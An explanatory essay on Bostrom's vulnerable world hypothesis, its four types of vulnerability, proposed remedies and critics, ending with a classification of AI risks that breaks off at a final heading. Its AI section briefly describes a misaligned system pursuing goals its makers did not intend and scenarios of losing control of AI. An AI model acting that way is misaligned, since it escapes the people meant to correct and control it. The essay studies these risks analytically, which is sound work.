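# What each type of civilizational vulnerability implies for governing AI

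## The four types of civilizational vulnerability

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that technological development will eventually produce capabilities that will almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world first becomes much better at policing and governing itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and precisely defined the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in the journal *Global Policy*, and sorted the technologies that could confirm it into four types. Each type favours a different response, so a disagreement about which type an AI risk belongs to quickly becomes a disagreement about what governments should do.

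### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and notes that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines.

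Loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. The exact version is a conditional. If technological development continues, civilization will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is the present world order, which Bostrom defines by three features:

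- *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours.
- *Limited capacity for global governance.* No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states or protecting global commons, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
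- *Diverse motivations.* A large population of people and states acts on a recognizably human range of motives. Many of them want money, power, status or comfort. A few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term "semi-anarchic" also covers the lack of complete control within them. Even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder, but a society can survive these failures as long as a single murderer can do only limited harm.

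Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent would be 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of the population, that is more than double the toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent on Bostrom's figures, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he is asking whether life in the default condition might go badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and a catastrophe well short of extinction could do that. He names a separate version of the hypothesis for extinction.

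Nick Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks the available evidence gives nobody grounds to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen approves of leaving the question open and offers a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that even in the default condition, civilization is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end near-inevitable. The two hypotheses are not strict opposites, and Nielsen expects people to hold positions anywhere between them.

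The fact that no person or natural event has yet hit on a simple recipe for ruin is weaker evidence than it seems that none exists. Chance events explore only a tiny fraction of what matter can do, whereas a person who understands chemistry can go straight to the dangerous part. Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each under a thin coat of oxide. Its inhabitants would never see a fire until they had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. Any of them could then start one that fed on the sand and the air and spread across the planet. The example is not evidence that Earth has anything similar.

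In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random, as if no one could know a ball's colour before drawing it. Technologies build on one another, so he thinks researchers could map them as a branching tree and identify many black balls before anyone draws them. Bostrom partly concedes this, suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. It is unclear how much warning such a map could give, but it would presumably give the least for the discoveries furthest from existing knowledge.

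### Type-1: easy nukes

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb that used it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one.

In his telling, Szilard sees the danger at once but cannot contain it. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which reveals the secret. Even if he convinces the US government to close the physics departments, some of the expelled physicists guess the reason, and scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. In the optimistic version, after the first few cities burn, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the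 wrong materials. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual alone, even if tiny, makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom supposes that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause such destruction, whether out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for revenge or extortion. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. That would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion, and they would not need to coordinate, because hundreds of separate attacks on separate cities would together cause the same devastation.

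The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use before it makes civilization vulnerable. Bostrom illustrates this with two cases that each take five semi-skilled people a year of work. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape destruction. A well-resourced terrorist group, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in 1995, would become much more dangerous, but this might not amount to a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", they produce a biological agent that kills billions when released at a single point. Only one group would have to succeed, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

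If *n* groups have the capability and each has an independent probability *q* of using it, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. In a hypothetical case with a thousand capable groups and a half-per-cent chance for each, the probability is above 99 per cent. That is the probability of devastation from bio-doom, but for the small bombs it is only the probability that at least one city is attacked, and devastation would take hundreds of successful attacks. So a technology qualifies as Type-1 if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, or if extreme harm is moderately easy to cause.

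All of this depends on the residual, about which Bostrom says little. Ćirković warns against imagining it as a fixed list of people, because its membership changes. He proposes that totalitarian rule and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of those who join it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whom the Cultural Revolution turns against humankind. A novel is weak evidence for an empirical claim, and Ćirković himself calls for further research. But if he is even partly right, the size of the residual depends on politics, not just on human nature.

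### Type-2a: safe first strike

Destruction can also become likely without becoming easier. Cold War arsenals peaked in 1986 at some 70,000 nuclear warheads, and only large states could build them. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, chiefly because an attacker could not find and sink all of the other side's missile submarines at once. Many nuclear strategists credit this secure second-strike capability for the relative stability of the later Cold War.

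Bostrom removes that protection by imagining a technology that makes the submarines easy to track. He also imagines weapons so fragile that one detonation destroys others over a wider radius, and launches so hard to detect that neither side can fire back while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. Whoever strikes first destroys the other side and survives more or less unscathed, or at least expects to. Even if neither government wants a war, fear that the other will strike first can be enough to start one, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

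In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the default condition, have incentives to do so. Fear is one such incentive, and gain could be another. If a new technology made land or raw materials much more valuable, conquest might become profitable again, which would add an economic motive to the existing causes of war.

Opinions still differ on how close the real Cold War came to this scenario. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, whom Bostrom also cites, thought nuclear war was very unlikely throughout the Cold War.

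### Type-2b: worse global warming

The third thought experiment also alters the physics, this time of climate change. When Bostrom wrote, typical forecasts implied warming of 3 to 4.5 °C by 2100 without significant action to cut emissions. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the same emissions might have caused 15 or 20 °C of warming. Bostrom also imagines that fossil fuels are cheaper and more abundant, that clean energy is more expensive, and perhaps that greenhouse gases build up for a long time without visible effect before temperatures rise sharply. He thinks the threat may be civilizational only if we also assume that geoengineering, deliberate intervention to cool the climate, does not work.

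A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating even though no single actor could cause it alone. A driver who fills a tank, for example, is not reckless and may not even be selfish by ordinary standards. But the driver gets the benefit while nearly all of the harm falls on other people, as is true for every other driver.

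### Type-0: surprising strangelets

Bostrom numbers the last type zero. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But a different calculation, for the Castle Bravo test of 1954, was wrong. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would react. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation.

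Suppose the error had been in the calculation about the atmosphere instead. Bostrom calls this scenario "Castle Bravissimo" but declines to use it as his model of accidental devastation. If the scientists had known that there was a 1 per cent risk and that a ten-year study could settle the matter, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Rivalry would then have caused the disaster, making it a Type-2a vulnerability in which the harm is possible rather than certain.

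Bostrom therefore counts a technology as a Type-0 vulnerability only if it carries a hidden risk such that the key actors, even if adequately coordinated, would decide to proceed, wrongly believing that the benefits outweigh the costs. His cleaner example is a high-energy physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and put the chance at practically nil, though their analysis could contain a flaw like the one in the Castle Bravo calculations. Bostrom admits in a note that even this case is not perfectly clean, because competition for national prestige helps to pay for particle accelerators.

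### What separates the types

Nuclear weapons appear in three of these four stories, so the types classify whole situations rather than technologies. A situation includes who holds the capability, what they know and what they stand to gain.

| Type | Who acts | How many it takes | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups | From a single group to hundreds, acting separately | Rare: a will to destroy, even at great personal cost |
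| Type-2a | States and a few other powerful actors | One or a handful | Ordinary: fear of a rival, security, gain |
| Type-2b | A mass of individually insignificant actors | A large share of them | Ordinary: money, status, convenience |
| Type-0 | Whoever first uses the technology | One project may be enough | Ordinary: an expected benefit, with the danger hidden |

The last column shows the main difference between Type-1 and both kinds of Type-2. Type-2 situations become dangerous when the incentive to take the harmful action appeals to normally motivated actors. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch a first strike would choose to do so, a world with a handful of them would be in little danger, just as the climate would be safe if only a small fraction of people chose to drive. In Type-1, almost everybody refuses, and the danger comes from the number of people able to cause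 the destruction. Bostrom suggests that Type-0 could count as the limiting case of Type-1, where no ill-intentioned actors are needed.

Devastation is not certain, even if the hypothesis is true. A vulnerability can close when affordable protection arrives, and the world can also achieve what Bostrom calls stabilization, a change in the default condition that keeps the vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. He lists four possible routes, which correspond to the parts of the hypothesis. The first is to restrict technological development. The second is to change people's motives, so that there is no longer a large population of actors with the full range of human motives. The third is to establish extremely effective preventive policing that can stop individuals and small groups before they carry out a highly illegal act. The fourth is to establish effective global governance that can solve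 the gravest coordination problems between states, even when their security interests work against a solution.

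## How a type of vulnerability points to a remedy

Bostrom chooses among these four routes by elimination. He argues that restricting technology and changing motives cannot protect civilization in general, and that several narrower measures cannot either, which leaves preventive policing and global governance. A general remedy has to work against any vulnerability that turns up, including one that nobody foresaw, so a measure is ruled out if it fails against even one type. The same measure may still be the best response to a particular danger.

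### The argument by elimination

The argument has four premises:

1. Civilization cannot stop technological development altogether, and would ruin its own future if it did.
2. No feasible change in people's preferences would remove more than a small part of the danger.
3. Secrecy, restricted materials, deterrence of individuals and greater caution each fail against at least one type of vulnerability.
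4. Extremely effective preventive policing would stop dangerous individuals, and effective global governance would restrain dangerous states and make reluctant ones cooperate.

If all four hold, a world needs both capacities before it has a general ability to stabilize itself.

The first premise follows largely from how broadly Bostrom defines technology. He includes scientific ideas and institutional designs, so a complete halt would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. These objections apply less to giving up a particular line of research. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, which could enrich uranium with less energy and a smaller plant. This could make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but that would hardly make up for making a bomb easier to build.

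### Changing what people want

Bostrom supports the second premise with two numerical arguments, one for Type-1 and one for Type-2b.

Suppose the apocalyptic residual has 10,000 members, all able to use some new technology. If the technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability, devastating civilization could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 attackers. Nobody knows the number in advance, so Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. A number between 1 and 10 is then as probable as one between 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the residual to 5,000 saves civilization only if the required number lies between 5,000 and 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, that interval has a width of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, out of a total of 4. The risk therefore falls by 0.3/4, or 7.5 per cent. The reduction would be 10 per cent over three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent over six, which matches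 the range Bostrom gives.

This result depends on the logarithmic assumption. If every number from 1 to 10,000 were equally likely, halving the residual would halve the risk. Under the logarithmic assumption, halving the risk would take a 99 per cent cut in the residual, to 100 people. Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could reduce the residual that much.

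He makes an exception for the period when only a few people can use a technology. Suppose that a single attack is enough to cause devastation and that each capable group has a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting one. Halving that chance lowers the probability of devastation from 99 to 92 per cent if there are 1,000 groups, but from 39 to 22 per cent if there are 100. Screening the staff of a certain kind of laboratory could therefore reduce the danger considerably for a few years, until the technology becomes easy enough for outsiders to use.

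For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines a private action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income. Civilization falls if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and a great moral improvement doubles it to 2 per cent, so that a person who earns $40,000 a year would give up $800 rather than $400 to avoid contributing to the disaster. The improvement would save civilization only if the action saves people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income. If the saving is smaller, too few people would have taken the action even without the improvement, and if it is larger, at least half of humanity would still take it.

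Bostrom does not say how likely savings of different sizes are, so his claim that this band is relatively narrow is a judgment. He bases his guess about the 1 per cent on how little most people give to global charity, but concedes that they might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. A slightly more benevolent public might also support stronger institutions, but the calculation leaves out this indirect benefit.

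Preferences matter most in Type-2a, where a handful of governments may hold the capability. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few states is difficult, but Bostrom thinks it is easier than changing the attitudes of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

### Secrecy, materials, deterrence and caution

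Secrecy fails when other people can make the same discovery, and a hint may be all they need. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb but refused to describe it fully. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who read the interview, went on to produce such a design.

Secrecy laws also have gaps. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but it does not bind an inventor who never applies for one. Several American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists' dispute over whether journals should publish certain avian flu studies may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Bostrom acknowledges that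 these examples may be misleading, because successful suppression might leave no public trace.

Controls on materials work well when a weapon needs something scarce, such as plutonium, but fail when the ingredients are everywhere, as glass and batteries are in the "easy nukes" story. Deterrence fails because some members of the apocalyptic residual would attack even if they were certain to get caught.

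Greater caution by one actor does almost nothing in a Type-1 or Type-2b situation, where others remain free to act, and may do little in a Type-2a situation. Greater caution by the first user of a technology could prevent a Type-0 disaster, provided that less careful users did not rush in afterwards. Risk assessment helps only if someone acts on the result, and publishing the result can spread dangerous knowledge.

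### What policing and governance add

Preventive policing addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities directly, because a state that can detect and intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction can stop even people it cannot deter. The same capacity does little to prevent a first strike, where the state itself is the danger. Bostrom suspects it could even increase that danger, since modern governments fought their bloodiest wars with the help of effective taxation, conscription and propaganda.

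For Type-2a, a sufficiently powerful global institution could order all states to dismantle the weapons and then inspect them as intrusively as necessary. It could also keep its own arsenal against any state that broke the agreement. For Type-2b, it could compel every state to bear its share of the cost. Constant surveillance of individuals would usually be unnecessary, because emissions build up slowly, authorities can penalize polluters afterwards, and the climate can tolerate a few who escape. Bostrom gives one counterexample, a growing "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join. States might need much stronger powers of surveillance and control to break it up.

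Some dangers require both policing and global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that declined to monitor its population, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would endanger everyone else. Policing would have to work inside every state, and only global governance could ensure that every state adopted it.

The table shows how each remedy applies to each type of vulnerability. Bostrom makes most of these assessments himself, and the rest, including most of those for Type-0, follow from his definitions.

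| Remedy | Type-1 | Type-2a | Type-2b | Type-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting all technological development | Infeasible and ruinous | Infeasible and ruinous | Infeasible and ruinous | Infeasible and ruinous |
| Changing preferences | Helps a little, more while few people have the capability | Helps, but difficult | Helps a little, in a narrow band of cases | Fails: nobody intends harm |
| Secrecy | Helps a little, until someone rediscovers the secret | Helps a little, until rivals catch up | Fails once the technology is in general use | Fails: the danger is unknown |
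| Restricting materials | Works if an ingredient is scarce, otherwise fails | Helps a little without agreement between states | Helps a little without agreement between states | Fails unless someone suspects the danger |
| Deterring individuals | Fails against the apocalyptic residual | Fails: the actors are states | Works within states that choose to enforce it | Fails: nobody intends harm |
| Greater caution | Fails | Helps a little | Fails | Helps, if reckless users do not follow |
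| Preventive policing | Works, if every state adopts it | Fails, and may make matters worse | Rarely necessary | Fails: the project is legal |
| Global governance | Helps by making every state police | Works | Works | Helps a little, by holding back later users |

The last column has a gap for Type-0 vulnerabilities. By definition, well-coordinated actors would still go ahead in these cases, so better coordination alone cannot prevent them. Bostrom claims only that the two capacities together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities.

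He also judges the remedies by different standards. He assumes that policing is "extremely effective" and that global governance is effective, but judges secrecy and material controls by how they would work in practice, even though perfect control of materials would also stop many attacks. This inconsistency weakens his case against deterrence less, because even certain punishment would not stop someone who is willing to die. But it means that the table compares the ideal performance of some remedies with the likely performance of others, and does not show which of them governments could achieve.

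### Differential technological development

Even if civilization cannot stop technology, it might influence the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. Researchers who followed it would avoid work on bioweapons, for example, and put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks or detecting secret weapons programmes.

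The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can. A vaccine is worth more before a pandemic than after it, and if protection cannot come first, a shorter wait for it still reduces the danger. If a new technology carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month until a defence existed, the total risk would be about 21 per cent with a two-year wait and about 11 per cent with a one-year wait.

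Developers often say that if they do not build something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if their work really made no difference to when an invention arrived, it would be a waste of time and money. If it does make a difference, even a month could matter. But changing when inventions arrive offers no lasting answer where attack remains much easier than defence. That could be the case even at technological maturity, when civilization has nearly all the capabilities it could ever have.

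It is also unclear who would pay for the protective work. Nielsen points out that many forms of safety are close to public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of them. He favours new financial instruments to fund protection, and considers taxes on technologies that harm third parties, including an "AI danger tax". He sees considerable overlap between Bostrom's principle and "d/acc", a programme of defensive acceleration proposed by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats defensive acceleration as one hope for a world where governments regulate AI only lightly. Since mutual assured destruction would not apply there, defenders would have to counter each offensive technology separately, and the report leaves open whether this could prevent catastrophe.

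Maxwell Tabarrok draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He argues that dangerous inventions usually have several possible antidotes. Surveillance of laboratories might stop bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. If every danger has an antidote, having more people inventing at once improves the chance of finding a danger and its antidote together, and faster progress shortens any time people are exposed to the danger before the antidote is found.

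The first part of this argument is correct but weak. If an urn of a hundred balls contains one danger and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. Drawing two at a time raises the chance that it comes first or with the danger to only 50.5 per cent. The point about speed is stronger, but it assumes that people can deploy an antidote as quickly as they can discover it. Tabarrok also assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, which Bostrom leaves in doubt.

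Tabarrok's criticism of regulation is harder to dismiss. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous research from protective research may block both. If governments banned laser enrichment, companies such as GE and Hitachi would probably obey and give up its peaceful uses, while North Korea might carry on. Tabarrok objects to error-prone governments deciding for everyone which research to avoid, because their mistakes last longer and leave nobody free to correct them. He does not object when individual researchers avoid work that looks dangerous.

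Partial measures can be worth taking. In biotechnology, Bostrom suggests background checks for some laboratory staff, stricter checks on customers, and letting a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA to order rather than allowing anyone to buy a synthesis machine. If two-thirds of all Type-1 risk came from biology, measures that halved the biological risk would cut the total by a third, far more than halving the apocalyptic residual would. He warns that such measures protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only temporarily, but thinks it might be prudent to begin with them. Proposals to restrict access to dangerous AI capabilities rest on the same reasoning.

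### From the hypothesis to a policy

Readers often take Bostrom's article as a plan for worldwide surveillance. Tabarrok, for example, calls such surveillance Bostrom's "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that Bostrom insists on surveillance in every state only for a particular case, in which a single release of a pathogen could kill billions.

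Bostrom concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that other reasons can outweigh. He adds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, *p*. A decision would also depend on the share of the danger that stronger governance would remove, *e*, the harm of devastation, *D*, and the expected disadvantages of the governance, *C*, including the danger of tyranny. Governance is worth having only if *p* × *e* × *D* is greater than *C*.

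Bostrom gives no estimate of *p* and says he will discuss almost none of the downsides that make up *C*. He acknowledges in a note that *e* could be negative, because either remedy might increase civilization's total vulnerability. For instance, leaders with vast powers of surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions that lead to Type-0 disasters. The inequality also doesn't settle whether governments should build these capacities before a specific danger appears, because that depends on how long the capacities take to build.

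The probability *p* is especially hard to estimate. Nielsen argues that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology that civilization might ever reach. Even if a cheap invention destroyed the world, that would show only that such an invention was possible, not that it had been nearly inevitable. People therefore rely on intuitions from their own fields, and Nielsen expects a physicist's to differ from an economist's. He also suspects that there are remedies other than Bostrom's, but does not say what they are.

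The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post on an early version of the article, objects to leaving aside the downsides of governance. Bostrom's reason for doing so is that they are already well known, but Hanson replies that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance in the far future should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He also cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely, extreme scenarios can favour more governance or less, and it may be very hard to weigh one kind against the other. He says existing institutions seem especially bad at dealing with such scenarios, citing the policy response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology.

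Hanson also objects that he had seen no data series to support the claim, made by many people in the technology world, that small groups could do more and more damage. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher whom Bostrom thanks in the article. Sandberg had plotted a historical index of weapon lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

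This counts against the claim that the world was already moving towards a Type-1 vulnerability. It counts less against the hypothesis itself, because a single discovery could break the trend, as "easy nukes" would have done in 1933. Hanson does not oppose stronger institutions, and he thinks the best lesson may be to improve governance so that people can have more of its benefits without the harms.

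In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim proposes adding a fifth danger to Bostrom's list, in which civilization collapses under an accumulation of technologies that are each harmless on their own. If a system needs all *N* of its components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). With a hundred components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing. Real failures can also share a hidden cause. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

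Manheim expects companies to spend too little on reliability, because a company that fails bears its own losses but not those of everyone who relied on it. Moderate spending could even add to the danger, by making failures rare enough for systems to become very complex before one occurs. He thinks that restricting technological development, strengthening global governance, and researching more resilient technologies would all help. Preventive policing and changing people's motives would not, because nobody intends the harm.

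Manheim presents this as a hypothesis that rests on several assumptions, and he grants that careful design has made computer networks robust. His fifth possibility also resembles Type-2b, as he recognizes by comparing its incentives to those behind climate change. If he is right, the case for global governance is somewhat stronger, and policing protects against a smaller share of the dangers than Bostrom's four types suggest.

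Ćirković offers his two proposals as additions to Bostrom's list, not criticisms of it. The first is the map of technologies, which he prefers to policing and governance because those react only after a danger has appeared. He accepts that Bostrom's call for more risk assessment could cover the map. The map then has the same limits as risk assessment. Someone has to act on it, and a detailed chart of undiscovered weapons would be useful to people who want to build them.

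Ćirković's second proposal, based on the Ye Wenjie effect, is to study the apocalyptic residual and shrink it by opposing totalitarianism and deradicalizing people. He fears a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance gradually becomes totalitarian and radicalizes more people, which then seems to justify more surveillance. Bostrom's logarithmic argument weakens both the case for shrinking the residual and the worry about enlarging it. If halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by about as little. The vicious circle would be a serious objection to policing if repression multiplied the residual many times over, but Ćirković doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

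## Deciding which type an AI risk belongs to

The same AI system can fall under several of Bostrom's types, depending on who uses it, what they want and what they know. Four questions drawn from his definitions help to sort the cases:

1. *Would the harm need a malicious actor?* If only someone bent on mass destruction would take the final step, the risk is Type-1.
2. *Do ordinary incentives favour the act?* If profit, fear or convenience would lead normal people or governments to do it, the risk is probably one of the two kinds of Type-2.
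3. *Can one actor cause the harm alone?* Among risks with ordinary incentives, a yes points to Type-2a. If the harm takes a great many actors who each contribute a little, it is Type-2b.
4. *Would well-coordinated and informed actors still go ahead?* If they would, and disaster followed, the risk was Type-0.

Bostrom uses "informed" to describe normally responsible people who have given a new technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny. It cannot mean all-knowing, since nobody who knew everything would cause a disaster by accident. "Coordinated" is also ambiguous. He notes that the officials who fund particle physics may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about safety, than taxpayers do. Similarly, AI companies could all agree to launch a system without consulting the public, who would bear most of the risk.

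### Four cases

| Case | Malicious actor needed? | Ordinary incentives? | One actor enough? | Would coordinated, informed actors go ahead? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone make a pandemic pathogen | Yes | No | Yes, if one release can spread worldwide | No | Type-1 |
| A state uses AI to disable a rival's forces | No | Yes: fear, advantage | Yes | No | Type-2a |
| Many firms deploy AI under competitive pressure | No | Yes: profit, survival | No | No | Type-2b |
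| A company launches a misaligned system that it believes is safe | No | Yes: expected benefits | Yes | Yes | Type-0 |

The pathogen case depends on how many people can create new pathogens. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to do so. They expect AI assistants to raise the number of people with the necessary skills by orders of magnitude. Suppose that one capable person in a million would release a pathogen that could kill billions. A group of 30,000 would then have about a 3 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of three million would have a 95 per cent chance. This calculation assumes that trained biologists are as likely as anyone else to want mass death, and that AI advice can replace their training and equipment.

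A different motive would change the type. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a robotics company that fears an attack by its own government. The company secretly develops a pathogen and a vaccine, releases the pathogen, and tries to bargain with the vaccine. This is closer to Type-2a because the company acts out of fear rather than a desire to end the world. The forum post *AI Safety in a Vulnerable World* argues more generally that where attack is easier than defence, people can cause the end of the world without wanting it, simply by being willing to risk destroying one another to protect themselves.

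The strike between states is Type-2a even if nobody orders the war. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever a rival crosses certain lines, and tighten the rules to look tough in negotiations. A small violation then sets off a chain of automatic attacks. The war is an accident, but governments that trusted one another would not have built the system.

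The actors in such a case can be hard to count. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that, for part of the Cold War, American authority to launch nuclear weapons extended several ranks down the chain of command. During the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. If many people inside a state can use a weapon, the danger is partly Type-1, and both diplomacy and screening those people matter.

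Critch and Tsimerman also imagine an economy in which robots do most of the work and hold most of the wealth. Landowners earn more from solar panels that power machines than from crops, and most people eventually starve. No single landowner wants this outcome or could cause it alone, so the risk is Type-2b. If one company's system could devastate civilization by itself, the risk would not be Type-2b, however many competitors the company had.

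The last case, a misaligned system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is the hardest to classify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that even if the world were safe from losing control of AI, people probably couldn't reliably prove it in advance. It therefore recommends planning as if a world vulnerable to loss of control will eventually suffer it. If this is right, developers who call a system safe can usually mean only that they have not found a serious danger, even though they know the system may have a hidden flaw.

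### When a risk is known

The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere shows why this distinction matters. If the danger had been real, but physicists had never thought of it or had wrongly calculated that it was zero, even a united world would have tested the bomb and caused a Type-0 disaster.

If the physicists know of a 1 per cent risk but go ahead because they fear a German bomb, the same disaster is Type-2a. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so that risk meant an expected 23 million deaths, not counting the loss of all later generations. A united world would presumably have waited for the ten-year study, and Bostrom wonders in a note why it would not have waited permanently.

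Fear of a rival's recklessness can be exaggerated, because a danger that threatens both sides can sometimes restrain the rival without any treaty. Bostrom mentions an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler. The possibility of such a reaction may have further reduced Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb.

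Knowing about a risk does not always remove it from Type-0. If the physicists had correctly put the chance at one in a trillion, a united world would probably have accepted it. A risk leaves Type-0 only when it is large enough, and waiting useful enough, that coordinated actors would hold back. Waiting is less useful if no amount of study can show that an AI system is safe. Actors must then either take the risk or give up the system indefinitely.

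People's values also affect the answer. Bostrom observes that delay matters more to someone who cares a lot about people already alive, because some of them die during it. About 60 million people die each year, and 1 per cent of the world's population is about 80 million, or roughly 16 months of deaths. Someone who cared only about living people, and was certain that an advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths, could therefore rationally accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction to get it 16 months earlier. Someone who also cared about future generations would wait much longer.

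If everyone shared the impatient view and lost the gamble, neither rivalry nor a hidden risk would be the cause. Bostrom's types have no clear place for a known gamble that everyone accepts. The closest is Type-0, but better testing would not prevent the loss, because people had already accepted the odds. Preventing it would require persuading them that the gamble was not worth taking.

### Three readings of an AI race

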